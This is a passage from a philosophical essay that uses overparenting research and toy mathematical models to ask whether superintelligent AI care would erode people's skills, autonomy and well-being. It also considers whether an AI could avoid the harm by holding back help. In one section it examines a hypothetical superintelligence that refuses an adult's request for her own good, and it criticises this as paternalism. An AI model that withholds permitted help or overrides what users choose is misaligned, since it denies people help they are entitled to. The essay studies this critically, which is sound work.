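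No one under such care could be certain it was permanent. Someone who saw a one percent chance of losing it each year would expect it to last about a century, but might still want her children to learn skills such as cooking in case it ended.

### Stretching the numbers

Suppose the highest pooled correlation with depression, the *r* of 0.20 from Hu and colleagues, were entirely causal, and depression rose with overparenting in a straight line. If we treat superintelligent care as parenting three standard deviations above average, we get

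$$0.20 \times 3 = 0.6$$

so depression scores would be 0.6 standard deviations higher. The average person would be as depressed as someone at about the 73rd percentile today, and about 24 percent of people would have scores that only the most depressed tenth have now. With the earlier guess that the causal part is 0.05 at most, the rise would be 0.15.

The fortnightly reports give a different number. Wang and colleagues found that autonomy satisfaction dipped by about 0.03 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra hovering, so three standard deviations of extra hovering would lower it by about 0.1. These standard deviations are smaller than the ordinary ones because they measure how much one mother varies from fortnight to fortnight. Most of the variation came from lasting differences between families, so three of them would equal at most about two ordinary standard deviations.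 On the questionnaire's own scale, a mother who went from the lowest possible hovering score to the highest would lower her child's autonomy satisfaction by about 0.17 points on a six-point scale.

The first calculation suggests a serious problem and the second a trivial one, but neither is a forecast, partly because the choice of three standard deviations is arbitrary. A mother can reach the top score on the questionnaires by solving every crisis she hears about. Total care would go beyond that score by an unknown amount. At ten standard deviations, the first calculation would give a rise in depression of 2.0 standard deviations, making the average person more depressed than about 98 percent of people now.

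Hardly anyone in the data is so extreme, either. If helicopter-parenting scores followed a bell curve, only about 29 of the 21,607 people in Hu and colleagues' meta-analysis would be three standard deviations above average. That matters because slight curves look straight in the middle of a distribution. Let *H* be helicopter parenting and *D* the rise in depression above that of a person with average parenting, both in standard deviations:

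$$D = 0.20H + qH^2$$

If *q* is zero, harm follows the straight line, and *D* is 0.6 when *H* is 3. If *q* is 0.05, harm speeds up and *D* is 1.05. If *q* is −0.05, harm levels off and then shrinks, and *D* is only 0.15. A study would need roughly 1,500 students to have a good chance of detecting a curve that slight, and most studies have far fewer. So all three forecasts would fit a typical survey, even though the highest is seven times the lowest.

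A more basic objection is that superintelligent care would change the relationship the studies measured. Steel calls such changes structure-altering interventions. Trott retells Steel's example of an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first everyone was better off. But growing two crops meant each had to be harvested quickly, so landowners began to rent combine harvesters. Poor villagers lost wages, and landowners no longer had a reason to provide the feasts and bonuses that had secured them workers. A forecast based on how the village worked before the project would have predicted the extra rice but missed the harm to the poor.

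The same could happen to a correlation of 0.20, which comes from students who will soon have to earn a living, whose friends will too, and whose parents' help will taper off. Superintelligent care would change all of those conditions, and the slope might become steeper, vanish or reverse.

### Predictions for adults under superintelligent care

The table gives the main findings, what each would predict, and how well the evidence supports the prediction. The ratings don't cover effect sizes.

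| Finding | Prediction for adults | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' participants did worse after losing an AI assistant | People cope worse if care ends or fails | Fairly good for people still learning; how long it lasts is unknown |
| Experienced doctors found fewer growths without AI after getting used to it | Adults lose skills they already had | Limited: one observational study |
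| Anxious children improved when their parents stopped helping them avoid things | Anxious adults stay anxious if care lets them avoid what they fear | Moderate, but only for people who are already anxious |
| Wang and colleagues found slightly lower autonomy satisfaction after extra hovering | People feel less free if they notice decisions made for them | Moderate; would apply even if care never ended |
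| Nursing-home residents with more autonomy had better well-being | Loss of choice lowers well-being even when care is good | Limited: mostly correlations |
| Children gave up sooner after an adult took over | Adults persist less at things they still do themselves | Weak: tests lasted minutes, and help for everyone may imply no doubt |
| Adults stayed about as confident after using an AI | Little self-doubt while care lasts | Moderate for hours or weeks, none for years |
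| Hu and colleagues found more anxiety and depression with more overparenting | More anxiety and depression | Weak: probably a small causal part, and several mechanisms may be absent |

The finding that makes people worry about overparenting is the one we have the least reason to apply to a superintelligence. The best-supported predictions come from experiments on practice and from treatments for anxiety, which were not mainly about helicopter parents.

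One reply to the whole table is that a superintelligence would know when not to help, which the next section considers.

### What questionnaires leave out

All of this evidence consists of symptoms, feelings and test scores, so it bears on whether people who lose autonomy become unhappy or less capable, but it can't settle whether losing autonomy is bad for people who stay contented.

Krook thinks it is, and that no reward could make up for it. He points out that defenders of slavery in the American South called slaves happy, and he quotes Frederick Douglass, who escaped slavery and wrote that slaves "sing most when they are most unhappy". But Douglass was describing how badly outsiders misread the slaves, which is a reason to distrust appearances but doesn't show that someone who is really contented has lost anything. For that, Krook relies on the intuition that a captive can't be truly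 happy.

The example still matters for measuring happiness. If Sparrow is right that people would try to please a superintelligence, they might say they were happy whether or not they were, both to it directly and on any questionnaire it could read.

An account that doesn't depend on feelings comes from London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*. They build on the economist Amartya Sen's idea that a person's freedom consists of the lives open to her, including those she doesn't choose. In a simplified form of their notation,

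$$Q = \{\, f(x; s, c) \;:\; x \in X,\ f \in F \,\}$$

Here *X* is the set of resources she could get, and *x* is the resources she uses. *F* is the set of ways she could use them, and *f* is one of those ways. Her society's conditions are *s*, her own characteristics, such as her eyesight, are *c*, and *Q* is everything she could do or be as a result. Superintelligent care might enlarge *X* enormously while disuse made *c* worse. She might be able to live in any country she liked but unable to find her way around it alone. Whether her freedom grew or shrank would depend on which change mattered more, and a survey of how she felt about the life she had would not show either change.

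Suppose a thousand people had lived in a superintelligence's care for thirty years, and every survey found them calm, cheerful and sure that their choices were their own. That would be strong evidence against the prediction that such care makes people anxious. Sparrow would still call them unfree, because the superintelligence could overrule them at any time. Someone who thinks only feelings matter would answer that they had lost nothing.

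## Whether a superintelligence could avoid the harm by holding back

The strongest objection to predicting the effects of superintelligent care from overparenting is that a superintelligence could hold back. Good parents do less as their children grow up, and a father who knows that his daughter needs practice at disputing bills can leave the next one to her. A superintelligence would know the research on practice and on feeling controlled, and if it wanted people to do well, it would leave them enough to do. Premise 3, that superintelligent care would set off the same mechanisms as overparenting, seems to assume a caregiver that helps whenever it can.

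According to this objection, constant help would do harm, but a better-informed caregiver would avoid that harm by holding back. The objection succeeds only if the harm comes from a lack of information.

### Parents who step back

One proposal from online discussion of AI is that a superintelligence should act like a good parent. It would let people make mistakes that do no lasting damage and pursue what they want even when it looks silly for a while. It would also support people as they learn and slowly withdraw the support as they become more competent, so that humanity's agency grows over time. The parent in this proposal wants the child to manage alone, which is close to the reverse of Hinton's analogy, where he wants a mother who can't bear to let her baby die.

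Experiments suggest that information helps parents hold back. Shachnai, Asaba and colleagues (2025), in *Pointing out learning opportunities reduces overparenting*, first asked 77 American parents of four- and five-year-olds about everyday tasks. The parents said they took over less on tasks they thought taught the child more, which were mostly academic. In two experiments, the researchers then told some parents that getting dressed was a chance to learn. Leonard and Shachnai, in *Over-engaged parenting and science achievement in early childhood*, give the result as an average of 4.4 takeovers when parents expected more learning and 8.6 when they expected less.

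Leonard and Shachnai also raised some parents' expectations of what their children could do. On average, those parents took over from their children 9.0 times, versus 12.3 and 14.1 times in two comparison groups. Without such prompting, parents underestimated preschoolers' abilities on 43 percent of tasks. A superintelligence would presumably know what a child could do and learn, so it would not need the prompting.

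But deciding to step back also depends on values. In *When Bayesians take over*, Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) modeled a parent watching a child repeatedly try something. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *c* the time and frustration each attempt takes. The parent doesn't know *p* and lowers her estimate of it after each failure. She takes over when waiting no longer seems worthwhile.

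If she knew *p* exactly, as a superintelligence almost might, the model would become very simple. On average the child needs 1/*p* attempts, so the parent should wait if

$$r_{\text{alone}} - r_{\text{over}} > \frac{c}{p}$$

Here *r*<sub>alone</sub> is the value of the child succeeding alone, and *r*<sub>over</sub> is the value of the parent finishing the task. Suppose each attempt loses 1 unit of value, and success alone is worth 30 units more than a takeover. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, waiting loses 20 units on average, so the parent should wait. If one in 50 succeeds, waiting loses 50 units on average, so she should take over.

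Shachnai and Kleiman-Weiner's team checked the model against data from 60 families in the dressing experiments, in which children put on unfamiliar hockey clothes in 11 steps. Parents took over more on harder steps, when they thought less of the child's ability, and when nobody had told them that dressing teaches skills. But the parents rated their child's ability afterwards, so some may have rated it low because they had just watched the child struggle.

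A superintelligence could estimate *p* and *c* better than any parent, but it could not estimate in the same way how much it matters that a person does something herself. Parents can decide that for a four-year-old, but a forty-year-old would expect to decide it for herself. The model also assumes that succeeding alone is worth more than having the caregiver take over. That is plausible for putting on a shin guard but not for diagnosing one's own illness, and it will be true of fewer tasks as the caregiver's solutions improve.

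### Which difficulties are worth keeping

In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) offer a way to choose what to leave to people. They define "friction" as the experience of difficulty while pursuing a goal. A washing machine removes excess friction, the tedious or insurmountable obstacles from which people gain little. A chatbot that produces a finished essay also removes beneficial friction, the moderate struggle through which people learn and come to see the work as their own. They think meaning increases with effort until the effort becomes overwhelming, then decreases.

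Some of their evidence is about meaning rather than skill. Adding friction to pointless tasks gave people a greater sense of purpose. People also asked for as much money for their own mediocre writing as for more polished writing by an AI. These findings, like the curve for effort and meaning, come from a single 2025 article that Inzlicht co-wrote, so they need confirmation from other researchers.

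A superintelligence that tried to remove only excess friction would have to judge each person separately, because the same task can be excess friction for an accountant and useful practice for a student. According to *Contemporary pedagogy?*, a difficulty stops being desirable when the learner lacks the skills to respond to it, so a teacher who wants to set difficulties well has to monitor the learner's competence constantly. A superintelligence could do that for everyone, but young adults in Howard and colleagues' study rated supervising someone's every move as very typical of helicopter parenting. So a superintelligence that held back expertly might have to supervise people more closely than one that solved everything for them.

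Zohar and colleagues also think that the right amount of help depends on age. People who have already learned to persevere can use AI to save time, but younger people may never learn to persevere if they skip the struggle. The case for holding back is therefore strongest for children. Adults who have learned to persevere may not need more practice at it, but they can still lose particular skills they stop using, as the colonoscopy study suggests.

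### An illustrative model of help and skill

A small model shows why holding back has a price. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from data. Let *h* be the share of a person's problems that a helper solves, and let *S* be her skill, the share of problems that she would solve alone. Each period, her skill changes by

$$\Delta S = 0.10(1-h)(0.7-S) - 0.05hS$$

The first term is what she gains from practice. It grows as the helper leaves her more problems and shrinks as she approaches 0.7, the highest skill she can reach. The second term is what she loses through disuse, which grows with the amount of help and with her current skill. If her skill is 0.4 and the helper solves half her problems, she gains 0.015 and loses 0.010, so her skill rises to 0.405.

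Her skill settles where the gain equals the loss, which is at

$$S^* = \frac{1.4(1-h)}{2-h}$$

The helper solves a share *h* of someone's problems and she solves a share *S*\* of the rest, so together they solve a share *h* + (1 − *h*)*S*\*.

| Share solved by the helper (*h*) | Skill without help | Success with help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
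| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.91 |

A helper that solves a quarter of her problems does her no good, because she gets worse at the rest by just enough to cancel the help. If it solves half, 3 more of every 100 problems get solved than without a helper, but her own skill falls by 23 points. Only heavy help improves her results much, and it takes away most of her skill. So in this model, simply helping less is a poor compromise.

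A clever helper could instead solve only the three problems in ten that she would have failed. If she lost no skill by not attempting them, she would stay at 0.70 and every problem would get solved. The holding-back objection works only if something close to this is true. People probably learn something from their failures, though, so even a helper that knew exactly which problems they would fail would leave them somewhat less skilled. A helper that taught might make up for this by raising the maximum skill above 0.70, but Bastani's hint-giving tutor only prevented a loss of skill.

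### What AI companies ask of their assistants

AI companies already have to decide when an assistant should hold back. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic rewrote in January 2026, allows the kinds of reliance on its assistant Claude that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can just provide it. The exceptions are when the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or when Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

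Anthropic also wants Claude to care about people's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is unwise, Claude should voice its concerns and then fix the bug the way the user asked.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". OpenAI aims to maximize users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible, and users can override some of the assistant's defaults.

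These rules would prevent some of the harm in the parenting studies, because a person who can refuse help has less reason to feel controlled. They may not prevent people from losing practice at doing things themselves. A woman might endorse, on reflection, letting an assistant handle her bills, then her travel, then her letters to her landlord, and only later notice that she no longer handles anything, which she never endorsed. Anthropic's exception for inferred interests could cover this case, but Claude would then be judging what was good for her, which is how paternalism starts.

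Both companies also wrote their rules mainly for assistants that people ask for help. Superintelligent care would solve problems before anyone asked, so there would often be no request to interpret and no moment for the person to reflect. The rules are also only statements of intent, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behavior might not always match them.

Some researchers have tried to train assistants to hold back. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues trained a coding assistant to increase the programmer's "empowerment", or ability to bring about changes they want. The assistant completes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a test with 18 people, participants preferred it to a more conventional assistant 78 percent of the time, and it made 38 percent fewer suggestions.

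This is encouraging evidence that people can like a helper that leaves decisions to them. But empowerment in this sense is closer to success with help than to unaided skill. The programmers never had to find out whether they could still write the predictable parts themselves. An assistant could increase what a person can achieve with its help for years while her own skill declined, as in the last column of the table.

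### Withholding help as control

Suppose the daughter, now forty, asks a superintelligence to dispute a bill, and it declines because she needs the practice. The refusal ignores what she wants, so it can be as controlling as taking over. It also implies that she can't decide which skills are worth having, much as her father implied that she couldn't deal with the bill.

Refusing to help someone isn't always a way of controlling them. If a friend won't do a woman's taxes because he is busy, she is as free as she was before. Parents also have ordinary reasons to stop helping, such as being tired or needing their money. In the Yale trial with parents of adults who were stuck at home, the parents cut back on accommodations they had been providing themselves, which was their decision to make. A superintelligence would have few such reasons, since it could dispute a bill for someone with almost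 no effort. Its main reason for refusing would be the person's own good, and refusing an adult for that reason is a standard case of paternalism.

It would also matter whether she could get the help elsewhere. The refusal would be a nuisance if she could hire a lawyer instead, but it would leave her without legal help if the superintelligence did all the legal work in the country.

Holding back could also hurt third parties. Doctors keep their skills by making diagnoses, but in the trial mentioned earlier, GPT-4 alone did better than the doctors who used it. If a superintelligence left some diagnoses to doctors so that they stayed in practice, patients would suffer from the doctors' errors, and most would not agree to that. A superintelligence could therefore hold back freely only where mistakes mainly hurt the person who makes them. Even then, it would have to decide how large a mistake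 to allow, since a late fee is probably worth the lesson but losing one's savings isn't.

Doctors could practice on invented patients, as pilots practice in simulators. But the superintelligence would then be creating difficulties for people, and artificial difficulties may not have all the effects of real ones.

### Difficulty that the caregiver could remove

People can build skill by working on problems made up for practice. Pupils learn from a page of fractions even though their teacher already knows the answers, and most of the experiments on practice used problems that the researchers had made up and could have solved in seconds. So a superintelligence could prevent much of the loss of skill by giving people exercises.

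A superintelligence might not be able to protect people's confidence by holding back. Suppose it steps in only when it knows that a woman would fail. Each rescue would then imply that it thought her unable, which help given to everyone would not. When it let her go ahead, she would know that she was going to succeed, so success might feel like something it had allowed and add little to her confidence. If it let her fail fairly often, she could no longer be sure of success, but it would be allowing failures it could have prevented.

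In *Harmful Options*, part of a 2008–2009 series of blog posts on "fun theory", Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that giving people more options doesn't always help them. His example was a video game with an easy way through that is always in view. A player who wants the challenge has to keep refusing the easy way, which spoils the game. A person who could ask a superintelligence to take over at any moment would face the same problem in everything she did.

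*Free to Optimize* suggests a partial solution. A powerful AI could give people a world with better rules, stable and understandable enough for them to plan their own lives, and then not intervene in particular cases. It might make sure that nobody starves, for instance, but stay out of quarrels between tenants and landlords. Difficulties would then come from the world and from other people, and nobody would be choosing them to improve a particular person. This removes the insulting message, because the AI never decides to step in for anyone in particular. Sparrow would still object that the AI could change the rules.

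The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), considers a world in which technology can do everything better than people can, including things we now do in our free time, such as exercising to stay healthy. He thinks people could still have purposes by taking on goals for the sake of the activity, as they do in games. A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to the hole, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Some goals also require a particular person to pursue them, such as keeping up a family tradition.

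The golf example suggests that a difficulty can matter even if someone could easily remove it. But golfers agree to the rules, while the forty-year-old did not agree to have a superintelligence refuse her request. She probably minds that someone else chose the difficulty for her more than she minds that it is artificial.

Neither golf nor exercises would make anyone needed, however. Perhaps most people only need to be given a responsibility, like the plants that residents cared for in Langer and Rodin's nursing home study, as long as something depends on them. But those residents lived among people who still had real work.

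### Letting each person set the level of help

If people should choose their own difficulties, a superintelligence could let each person set *h* for each part of her life. She might hand over her taxes entirely and accept no help in her garden. This would answer most of the objection about control, so whether it works depends on what people would choose.

Psychologists have found that people usually take the easiest route to a goal, but also seek out effort and value what they worked for. Zohar and colleagues call this the effort paradox. They cite research in which people said they preferred ease but consistently rated lives with effortful engagement as more desirable and morally better. Rating a life highly takes no effort, though, and someone may admire effort in general and still avoid it in a particular case. Liu's participants were free to ask for hints, but most of those who used the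 assistant said they had mainly asked for answers.

People also misjudge how help affects them. According to *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning*, conditions that make learning feel easy often lead learners to overestimate how much they have mastered. Renée Gosline, a professor who studies how people work with AI, says in UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction* that people often don't notice when friction improves their performance. People who set their own level of help would therefore tend to set it too high, even by their own standards.

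*Dealing with Desirable Difficulties*, however, reports that difficult ways of studying feel most effortful at first. With longer use and some guidance, students come to see them as more effective and less effortful. So people who got past the early stage might keep choosing difficulty without any pressure, as runners do.

The illustrative model suggests why many would never get that far. Suppose a woman with a skill of 0.70 lets the helper take over nine problems in ten. Her success jumps to 0.97 and then drifts down to 0.91 as her skill decays, so she never does worse than she did alone. If she later turns the help off, her success drops to 0.13, and she needs ten periods of practice to get back to 0.50. Keeping the help is easier at every moment, even if at the start she would have preferred to stay skilled. Zohar and colleagues describe a similar vicious cycle, in which AI replaces effort,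 the motivation that comes from effort fades, and people depend on AI even more.

A person could protect herself by deciding in advance to limit the help she receives. She might spend one month a year without help in areas she cares about, to see what she could still do. She might also ask the superintelligence to wait a week before acting on any request for more help. When she regretted this in the middle of a hard problem, the superintelligence would have to choose between her current wish and her earlier one. A waiting period seems a reasonable compromise, because she would still get the help if she still wanted it after the wait. But she would have to be able to see the rule and repeal it, or it would become another way of controlling her.

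Someone would still have to choose the starting level of help, and many people would probably never change it. Children could not choose for themselves, so whoever chose for a child would largely determine which skills she had by the time she was old enough to choose. If she had never disputed a bill, for example, she would have to decide whether to learn how without knowing what it was like.
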